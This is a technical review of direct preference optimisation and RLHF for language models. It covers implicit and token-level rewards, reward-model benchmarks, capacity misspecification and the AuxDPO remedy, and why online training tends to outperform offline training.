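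Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Gemma 2B with a new set of prompts and found that explicit rewards gave better labels than implicit ones. Ordinary DPO had raised the win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with explicit labels but only 11.1% with implicit ones. The two studies are compatible if implicit rewards work best on prompts that resemble their training data, since Chen and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback. The length penalty may also explain some of the difference.

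### Rewards for individual tokens

The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens, which raises the possibility that each term measures how much that token contributes. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, develop this idea by treating each token as a separate decision. For a partial answer $s$, define its value as

$$V(s) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\, y \text{ begins with } s\big].$$

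This is $\beta\log Z$ before the first token and the true reward once the answer is complete. At the predicted optimum, when the reward depends on the complete answer, each token's implicit reward is the change in value that it causes:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} = V(y_{\le t}) - V(y_{<t}).$$

In the earlier example, two of the three answers begin with "Dear" and one with "Hi". With $\beta = 1$, the value is 1.61 both before the first word and after "Dear", so "Dear" has an implicit reward of zero. The better continuation of "Dear" gets +0.59 and the worse one −1.61. These two answers therefore get all their implicit reward from the part where they differ, although the labels compare only whole answers.

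In reinforcement learning, a *Q-function* gives the value of each possible next step. Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model's raw token scores are the optimal Q-function for *some* token-level reward. Like the existence of the implicit reward, this is a mathematical identity, so it holds even for badly trained models. The empirical claim is that DPO training on real labels produces token rewards that identify which words make a response better or worse.

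Their evidence for this is a few examples. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. When they coloured each token by its implicit reward, the altered words stood out, while the rewards of the other words hardly changed. The second error was visible even though it came after the first.

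These examples show that credit assignment can happen, but not how often, because the researchers did not count how many errors a tuned model finds or how many correct words it marks as errors. Credit can also go to the wrong words, because each label applies to a whole response. If the only training pair prefers a letter that begins with "Dear" to one that begins with "Hi", a model can fit the label equally well by rewarding the greeting or the rest of the letter. Which part gets the credit then depends on additional training pairs or on how the network generalises.

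The value-function view also predicts that searching for the most probable answer under a DPO policy amounts to searching for one with a high reward, after allowing for the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and extends the most probable ones. With five beams, win rates against the human-preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. The researchers interpret the decline as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. But beam search can also help models without preference training, so the gain only modestly supports the theory.

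### Ordinary language models and newer benchmarks

If any language model's token scores define a reward, a model without DPO training might also serve as a judge. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests such a reward on a benchmark of 1,097 tasks. Each task has four answers in different styles and a set of prompts that each call for one of them. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to a workshop for teenagers. A good reward has to rank the answers differently when the prompt changes. The table gives accuracy on pairs, in per cent.

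| Model | How it produces a reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Explicit reward model | 70.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Explicit reward model | 62.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Implicit reward after DPO | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Verifier | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | EndoRM, from the model's token probabilities | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Written ranking of all four answers | 58.2 |
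| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Written score for each answer | 43.8 |

The implicit reward of Tülu 3 scores only slightly better than guessing and 7 points below the explicit reward model built on the same base. In picking the best of four answers, where guessing would score 25%, the implicit reward scored 31.1% and the explicit one 39.3%. Zhou and Li used released models and did not match their training data, so the gap may not come entirely from how each model computes its reward.

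Qwen's score of 61.3% shows that a general chat model can contain a usable reward without separate training as a judge. This is limited support for the theory, because Qwen's developers had already tuned the model to follow instructions, and the benchmark tests whether models follow instructions about style. Li also helped to develop EndoRM. Qwen did better as a verifier. Its lowest score was below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because the benchmark counts ties as errors.

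Language models generated all the prompts and answers in *RMGAP*, and the answers to maths and coding tasks are all correct, so the benchmark measures fit to a requested style more than quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses prompts written by people and tests a wider range of skills. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, so the older RewardBench results probably overstate how reliable implicit rewards are.

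## The model's capacity to express the reward

DPO can only find an implicit reward that some setting of the network's parameters produces. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that a network can represent, one for each setting. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls a target policy *realisable* if it belongs to this set. DPO's target is the predicted optimum, so realisability means $\pi^*\in\Pi$. Equivalently, the true reward must belong to

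$$\mathcal{R}_\beta = \left\{\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;:\; \theta \text{ is a setting of the parameters}\right\},$$

apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt. When it doesn't, the model is *misspecified*.

The standard derivation treats the policy as a table of freely adjustable probabilities, which guarantees that the policy can express the reward. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can express only a low-dimensional subset of all rewards.

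Counting a model's parameters isn't enough to determine whether it can express the true reward. The model can express almost none of the conceivable rewards, but human preferences aren't drawn from them at random. For example, a reward that depends only on whether an answer opens with a greeting requires changing just one next-token distribution per prompt.

### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues work out what DPO does when the true reward is not expressible. They assume unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and perfect optimisation. Let $n(x,y,y')$ be the number of comparisons between two answers. DPO then chooses the expressible reward that minimises

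$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)\Big).$$

Each term measures how badly the implicit reward predicts the labellers' choices on one pair. If the model can express the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the counts determine which pairs the model fits well. Similarly, the slope of a straight line fitted to points on a curve depends on where most of the points lie.

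### Three answers and one parameter

Their example has one prompt and three answers, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so it gives each answer a probability of one third. Raising $\theta$ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely.

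| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of βθ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 3 | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| 2 minus 3 | 2 | −βθ | −2 |
| 1 minus 2 | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |

No value of $\theta$ fits all three pairs. If nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, DPO fits that pair and ends near $\beta\theta = 1$. With $\beta = 10$, the probabilities become about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. Answer 1, the second-best, is now the most likely, and answer 2, the best, is the least likely. The expected reward falls from 1 to about 0.97. The labels were correct that answer 1 is better than answer 3, but the model could only raise the probability of answer 1 by lowering that of answer 2.

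Other pair counts give other policies, all with $\beta = 10$:

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, only pair 1–3 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.968 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of 1–3 and 5 of each other pair | 0.347 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.987 |
| DPO, equal counts | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 1.014 |
| Best one-parameter policy for the RLHF objective | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 1.018 |
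| Free table | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 1.067 |

Gopalan and colleagues simulated the 50–5–5 case and report a larger drop, to 0.895, which matches $\beta = 1$. More labels or a better optimiser would not help in any of these cases. The condition that Yang and colleagues place on the reference model would not help either, because it already holds here for every pair.

The lopsided counts are essential to the failure, though. The paper's general set-up draws both answers from the reference model, and this reference model would produce the three pairs equally often. DPO would then raise the expected reward almost as much as RLHF does. The agreement is no accident. Let $s(y)$ be the rate at which $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ changes with the parameter at the reference model. When $\beta$ is large and the reward gaps are small, both methods give

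$$\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r^*,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

provided that the pairs come from the reference model. In the example the right-hand side is −0.5, and DPO with equal counts reaches −0.43 because gaps of 1 and 2 are not very small. The example is therefore most worrying for datasets whose answers came from other models, which are common.

### Giving DPO room for what the model cannot express

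For large $\beta$, the RLHF solution depends on the reward only through the sum $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. Two rewards with the same sum lead to the same policy. In the example the sum is $(r_1-r_2)/3$, so the true reward splits into two parts:

$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\;0.5,\;0) + (1.5,\;1.5,\;0).$$

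The model can express the first part of the reward. The second part doesn't affect the RLHF solution, but it distorts the DPO solution because DPO trains the model to fit it.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each answer in the loss. The numbers must satisfy $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = 0$, so they can represent only the part of the reward that does not affect RLHF. The developer discards them after training. In the example, they settle at 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the policy reaches $\beta\theta = -0.5$ regardless of the pair counts.

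The guarantee holds only for large $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO still gives $\theta = -0.5$ and an expected reward of 1.20, but the best policy for the RLHF objective has $\theta \approx -1.0$ and a reward of 1.42. Language model developers often use a $\beta$ of 0.1 or less.

### Results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues fully fine-tuned three models with DPO and AuxDPO and tested the results on RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a set of 12,000 exam questions with ten options each, which they turned into pairs of a correct and an incorrect option. In one setting they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the benchmarks. The table shows the percentage change in ranking accuracy relative to the starting model.

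| Model and test | Same benchmark, DPO | Same benchmark, AuxDPO | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
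| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO had higher ranking accuracy than DPO in all twelve comparisons, by 6 to 29 points. Ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the predicted optimum, but Llama 3.1 8B also wrote better answers with AuxDPO. Before training, it answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

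Small differences between DPO variants may be due to chance. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of many variants and tested it on the maths benchmark GSM8K. Even ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. AuxDPO's leads are larger and probably not due to chance, but it is harder to establish what caused them.

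### Does the remedy's success identify the cause?

Part of AuxDPO's 12-point lead over DPO on MMLU-Pro has an explanation other than its correction for misspecification. After training on UltraFeedback, IPO and DPO-Positive reached 31.7% and 32.6% accuracy, gaining nearly half as much over DPO, although neither corrects for misspecification or helps a network express more rewards.

A more serious doubt is whether AuxDPO differs from DPO on large models. In theory, its constraint is a sum over all possible answers, but in training the sum covers only the answers in the data. UltraFeedback supplies about 340,000 pairs, or 680,000 answers, while the smallest of the three models has about 600 million parameters. With so many more parameters than answers, the answers' gradients will normally be linearly independent. The constraint can then be satisfied exactly only if all the auxiliary numbers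 are zero, which would make AuxDPO identical to DPO.

Gopalan and colleagues acknowledge this trivial solution and force the auxiliary numbers away from it. They enforce the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, and cap each number at 1, so the auxiliary numbers can shift a pair's log-odds by up to 2. These numbers may work partly by absorbing the effect of mislabelled or unusual pairs that would otherwise strongly influence the policy. This would help a perfectly flexible model too.

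Because the gradients are linearly independent, small parameter changes could, to a first approximation, produce any set of implicit rewards on the training answers, so the model is not misspecified on those answers. Misspecification could therefore explain DPO's poor results only through answers outside the dataset, or through gradients so nearly dependent that the necessary parameter changes are no longer small.

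Varying capacity is a better test of the cause. The researchers trained only the last 25%, 50% or 75% of the network's layers, and in some runs only the last layer or a small adapter inside it, with 20 random seeds. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO at the lowest capacities. That fits their explanation, but a more telling prediction is that the lead shrinks as capacity grows, and they do not address this in their summary of the trends. Running AuxDPO without its constraint would also help, because if the gain survived, the auxiliary numbers would be working as a general regulariser. A comparison with RLHF would be useful too, since the theory predicts that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF policy, but the language model experiments compare it only with other direct methods.

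### When the reward model or the policy is too small

RLHF avoids the failure in the one-parameter example only because it has the correct reward. Shi and colleagues compare the methods when the reward model or the policy may be too small, again assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They score each policy on the RLHF objective, using the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
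|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, RLHF may not |
| Policy cannot represent the optimum | RLHF finds the best policy available, DPO may not | Either method may win |

When only the policy is too small, RLHF learns the exact reward and searches for the policy that earns the most from it, while DPO searches for the policy that best predicts the labels. Shi and colleagues construct a case where DPO still does worse than RLHF even when trained on fresh answers from the current policy. When only the reward model is too small, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, which DPO avoids by training the policy directly on the labels. If both networks are too small but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, which extends the equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues.

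Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely than the reward model to lack the necessary capacity. A reward model only has to score finished answers, whereas the optimal policy must adjust each token's probability using the value function from the previous section, which averages over everything the reference model might write next. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that this can break realisability even when the reward is a simple weighted sum of features. Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian cycles are an example, since with a small $\beta$ the optimal policy would have to find a valid cycle, not just check one.

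Learning the harder target may also take more data. Shi and colleagues study two-token answers whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Averaging over the second token spreads the policy's target across many features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's error can shrink like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's can shrink no faster than $d/n$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, DPO's rate is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. The reward model achieves its rate only by limiting the number of features it uses, which takes a lot of computation. An estimator that needs less computation has an error bound of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The limit on DPO applies once $n$ reaches the order of $d^2$, where this bound is larger than $d/n$, so the proof doesn't show that this estimator beats DPO.

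One study tested the four cases by training GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. It weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Over three runs, RLHF did better than DPO with the weak policy and a perfect reward. DPO did better with the full policy and a weak reward model, and also when both were weakened.

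The results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment changed more than capacity. In the perfect-reward runs, RLHF used the true reward and did not have to learn it from preferences. RLHF also beat DPO with the full policy when the rewards were on a larger scale, so freezing may not explain its lead with the frozen policy. The DPO runs used the online version, which collects labels on fresh answers, while the weak reward model learned from a fixed dataset. Nobody checked whether the full network could represent the optimum, so the experiment shows the effect of making a network smaller but not whether an ordinary one is too small.

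### Are large networks flexible enough?

The obvious reply is that modern networks are so large that they behave like tables whose entries can be set freely. Some theoretical work assumes this. For example, *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) assumes that language models of a fixed architecture include the optimal policy, and calls this assumption standard.

The reply has good support on training data, since the implicit rewards in Razin and colleagues' experiments ranked nearly every training pair correctly. But rewards can rank answers correctly even when the gaps between them are wrong, and the predicted optimum also assigns probabilities to answers that nobody compared. A network could fit every training pair exactly and still be unable to fit the true reward across all prompts and answers.

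*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed reward model. When the reward model gave only a verdict, larger policies earned higher ratings from a separate learned judge. When the reward model reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy's ratings peaked highest but began to decline after about 130 steps, compared with 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Neither trend isolates what the network can express, because a larger policy also starts from a better reference model and may exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner.

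A more direct measurement would use a known reward, such as the score from an existing reward model, and train on exact Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of single labels. The lowest possible DPO loss would then be known, because it is the average entropy of those probabilities, and a model that can express the reward can reach it. In the one-parameter example with equal counts, the loss stays 0.14 above this minimum however long training lasts. The experiment would need new prompts and answers at every step, so that the network could not reach the minimum by memorising the training data.

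A loss above the floor could also mean that the optimiser got stuck. Continuing training from the final policy with different pair frequencies would show whether the model had reached a compromise between pairs. New frequencies would not move the policy from a realisable optimum, because every pair's gradient is zero there, but at a projection the gradients cancel only in the weighted sum. In the example, comparisons of answers 1 and 3 push $\theta$ up exactly as hard as the other two pairs push it down, so making any one pair more common would immediately move the policy.

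If the policy changed when the pair frequencies changed, this could mean that the network was too small or that the optimiser had got stuck. Repeating the run with a wider network, or with more trainable layers, would help distinguish the two. If the excess loss and the sensitivity to pair frequencies both shrank towards zero, limited capacity would be the likely cause. Training the original network with RLHF on the same known reward would then show how much expected reward DPO had lost through its compromise.

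## Coverage and the gap between offline and online training

A fixed dataset of answer pairs gives no guidance about other answers, even to a network that can express the true reward. Offline training, which uses only such a dataset, therefore depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the answers in the pairs represent those the trained policy will produce. Online training samples answers from the current policy and has usually produced better models. Researchers disagree about whether coverage is the reason.

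Suppose every pair for a prompt compares answers A and B, which labellers like equally. The reference model gives A and B a probability of almost 50% each, and gives a third answer, C, a probability of $10^{-20}$. If C is no better than the others, the predicted optimum is essentially the reference model. Now suppose that DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ leaves the implicit rewards of A and B both 0.05 too low. The gap between them is still zero, so the loss on the pairs is unaffected. But each log-ratio is 0.5 too low, which reduces A and B to about 30% each. The remaining 39% goes to C, which becomes the most likely answer.

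This policy is about 17 nats from the reference model, and the distance grows without limit as C's reference probability approaches zero. Song and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, without global coverage, a policy's implicit reward can be almost exact on the reference model's answers even though its RLHF objective is minus infinity.

RLHF's KL penalty, computed on fresh samples, limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. The policy that maximises the objective must score at least as well on it as the reference model does, so if learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. This bound is loose. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it allows 20 nats, which would let a policy always give an answer that the reference model writes once in 485 million attempts.

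Missing pairs do less harm if the network generalises in the right direction. Song and colleagues describe a policy whose scores depend on two features. Answer A has only the first feature, C has only the second, and B has half of each. Each answer starts with a probability of one third. If the pairs show that B beats A by a reward gap of 1, fitting them also makes C beat B by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of A, B and C become 9%, 24% and 67%. A and B, the two answers in the data, have both become less likely, which is correct if C really is the best answer.

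### Why offline and online training should agree

The equivalence theorem that Swamy and colleagues prove is easiest to follow without a reference model and with $\beta = 1$. Every policy then defines a reward, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly these rewards and no others. The first stage of RLHF picks the one that makes the recorded labels most probable. Offline training searches the same set by the same criterion, so it finds the same reward, $\log\hat\pi$. The second stage of RLHF then maximises average reward plus entropy $H$:

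$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The maximum is at $\pi = \hat\pi$, the policy that offline training already found. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the policies that fit the labels best among all distributions, both with and without the reference term.

The conditions do not include good coverage. If no pair contains C, the labels constrain neither its explicit reward nor its implicit one, and the two methods share the same optima, including the bad ones. Song and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they assume a limit on the explicit reward but not on the implicit one. This assumption is reasonable, since developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, but under it the two sets of rewards no longer match. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unlimited explicit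 reward for C would make RLHF fail in the same way.

Sampling new answers also adds no information about people's preferences. When a reward model labels those answers, its labels are based only on the original preference pairs and the pre-trained network. Any advantage of online training therefore needs an explanation.

### Controlled comparisons in 2024

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model as a substitute for human judgement. They used it to relabel the response pairs in four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chatbot Arena conversations. Offline policies learned from these pairs. Online policies learned from their own answers, labelled by a smaller preference model fitted to the same pairs.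 Both used the IPO loss and the same starting model.

At equal KL divergence from the reference model, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline policies, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs.

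One test of coverage used every pair that an online run had generated. The pairs were shuffled, and a new policy was trained on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Training on the shuffled pairs hardly improved on ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did not hurt performance.

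Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone cannot explain the gap. Their test does show that the order of the data matters, which it would not if training always reached a single minimum of the loss. But the shuffled pairs came from a different policy as it trained. If the new policy starts producing different answers, the pairs may contain nothing to correct it, whereas an online run would sample those answers and label them. The experiment shows that a more varied dataset is not enough to close the gap, but coverage of the policy's own answers could still matter.

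Another of their tests is consistent with this interpretation. They built a dataset from the answers of fully trained online policies. These answers were much better than the original ones, but offline training on them improved only slightly on the starting model. Offline training did improve when the pairs came from a model close to the starting one, so better answers evidently don't help much when they are far from what the policy currently writes.

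The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies, but their implicit rewards ranked fewer than half of the fixed preference pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for the offline policies. Larger policies did not close the gap in win rate, which is evidence against limited capacity as its main cause.

Song and colleagues tested the missing penalty more directly. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates that penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. (Yuan and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated method.) The table shows results on Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three runs.

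| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO distance from reference | HyPO distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 nats | 27.1 nats |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 nats | 49.0 nats |

The fresh samples have no labels, so the gain of 4 to 6 points cannot come from extra information about quality. It may come from penalising drift outside the data, as the theory suggests, or from a stronger penalty overall. Running DPO with a larger $\beta$, chosen so that training ends at the same distance from the reference model, would distinguish between these explanations. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so the penalty explains at most part of the gap.

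### The same loss, data and starting point

Swamy and colleagues tried to match the conditions of their theorem as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. The reward model started from the same network as the policy, with one linear layer added, and was trained on the same human preferences. For each prompt in an online round, the policy generated 25 summaries, and those with the highest and lowest reward model scores formed the new pair. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones on 600 prompts. The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

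| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the fine-tuned model took as many gradient steps as offline DPO and beat it by about 6 points at both sizes. With 600 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the agreement between the two sizes makes the gap more credible. The runs in the last row are less directly comparable because they also used the offline DPO policy as their new reference, which weakens the overall penalty.

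The methods were closely but not perfectly matched. In the online runs, the researchers multiplied the token scores by 10 to match a sampling temperature of 0.1, so the same nominal $\beta$ may not have imposed the same penalty for both methods.

Swamy and colleagues argue that regularisation cannot be the whole explanation, because both methods used the same regulariser and because SimPO does well without a reference model. The argument from the shared regulariser is weak, because the DPO loss restrains the policy only through the answers in its pairs. When those answers are sampled from the policy itself, the same loss restrains it where it is likely to drift. This is the difference that Song and colleagues describe.

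On-policy sampling might instead make the optimisation easier even if the samples add no information, just as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online round. Win rates barely moved, from 56.1% to 56.6% and from 60.8% to 61.2%. Adding redundant samples therefore helped little, but the test doesn't show whether samples from the current policy are easier to learn from than the same number from another source.

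In a separate check, Swamy and colleagues measured, without GPT-4o, the objective that both methods are meant to optimise, which combines the likelihood of the labels with a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. An online round after offline DPO still improved this objective. Offline DPO had therefore not reached the best attainable value, either because the optimiser stopped too early or because the DPO loss did not penalise drift outside the data.

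Online training might also do better because a reward model makes better use of varied data than a policy does, and the human preferences covered summaries from many different models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human pairs with pairs written by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO scored 56.8%, online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model scored 58.8%, and online DPO starting from the offline policy scored 65.2%. Adding the online round after offline DPO still gained 8.4 points, which shows that the advantage does not depend on varied data.

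The result also supports the coverage explanation more than Swamy and colleagues allow. Once the offline pairs came from the starting policy, the gap between training offline and online from that policy shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is within sampling error. They call this unsurprising because the online round relabels similar samples, but it suggests that the source of the answers accounts for most of the original gap. The later 8.4-point gain is also consistent with the coverage explanation, because the policy had changed by then and the old pairs covered its answers less well. An extra offline pass over the same pairs would show how much of that gain came from additional training.

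Tests by Swamy and colleagues supported the idea that **the explicit reward model judges better** than DPO's implicit reward. With the 1.4-billion-parameter network, the explicit model gave held-out human preference labels an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward, where 0.5 is chance. An implicit reward trained without a reference model scored 0.567. The explicit model was also the best at picking a summary from 25 samples. Swamy and colleagues accept this difference but ask why it arises when all the rewards come from the same network and data.

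### Easier to judge than to write

Swamy and colleagues explain the gap between offline and online training by proposing that, where checking an answer is simpler than writing one, a network needs fewer labels to learn a good reward than to learn a good policy. Online training uses the labels only to learn the reward, then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training must search among all policies. They prove that RLHF is equivalent to fitting the labels directly within that smaller set of policies if the network can represent the optimal policy for every simple reward.

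Experiments that varied the sizes of the reward model and the policy suggest that a simple reward is enough for summarisation. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. With a small policy, enlarging the reward model didn't help, but enlarging the policy did.

The account predicts that online training should lose its advantage where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

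- For two-word summaries, there is almost nothing to plan. An online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- For summaries scored by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden human-written summary, judging requires knowing that summary. An online round changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it to 0.358.

Both predictions were correct, but both changes also improve coverage. The two-word task does so by shortening the answers. Suppose the trained policy makes each token of an answer 1.2 times as likely as the source of the pairs did. Over 53 tokens, the limit for ordinary summaries, the whole answer becomes about 16,000 times as likely. Over 5 tokens, the limit for the two-word task, it becomes only 2.5 times as likely. The ROUGE-L experiment improves coverage because its pairs came from the fine-tuned model's own samples. Its result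 also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that a reward model with no access to the hidden summary can't predict the score well, so it can do little to improve any policy.

The gap should also depend on the amount of data, and should vanish with unlimited labels, because offline training could then learn the policy just as well. Swamy and colleagues varied the fraction of the preference data they used, and the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points. They suggest that summarisation needs far more labels than the dataset contains. That may be true, but if so, the experiment did not test the prediction.

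Swamy and colleagues also say that an implicit reward model must in effect learn to generate before it can fit the labels. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues contradicts this claim, because its model judged routes almost perfectly but never generated a valid one.

The experiment included no online training, so it does not refute the claim about policies. A model that can judge routes but not write them is a natural candidate for online training. But online training would also fail if the policy never sampled a valid route, because the reward model would have only invalid routes to compare.

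### How sampling improves coverage

Recent theory treats coverage as changing during training. If the starting policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs sampled from it will contain that answer. If the first update raises the answer's probability to 20%, 36% of the next pairs will contain it, and the labels will provide much more information about it.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this feedback can speed up DPO greatly. They assume Bradley-Terry labels and a policy whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Let $C$ measure how poorly policies within a distance $R$ of the optimum cover it, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error in the weights. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of labelled pairs required are

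$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the counts are 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,700 online. Poor coverage initially raises the number of pairs for both methods, but as the required precision increases, it keeps adding pairs only for offline training.

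The theorem assumes that every round brings new labels from the true preferences. It explains why labelling fresh answers is efficient, but not why a reward model fitted to the old labels should help, the puzzle Swamy and colleagues raise.

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM choosing the better of two sampled answers. Three passes of DPO over fixed pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. With online training, the win rate was 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. On Reddit summaries, offline DPO stopped improving after one pass over the first round's pairs, while online DPO kept improving for five rounds. Each online round used new reward-model labels, so the summary experiment does not separate the benefit of fresh answers from the benefit of more labels.

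### How optimisation can destroy coverage

Online training can also make coverage worse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the average number of samples a policy needs to produce a best-possible answer. They study REINFORCE, the basic method from which PPO and GRPO derive. When each answer has its own score, REINFORCE changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The scores of common, fairly good answers can therefore rise faster than those of rare, better ones.

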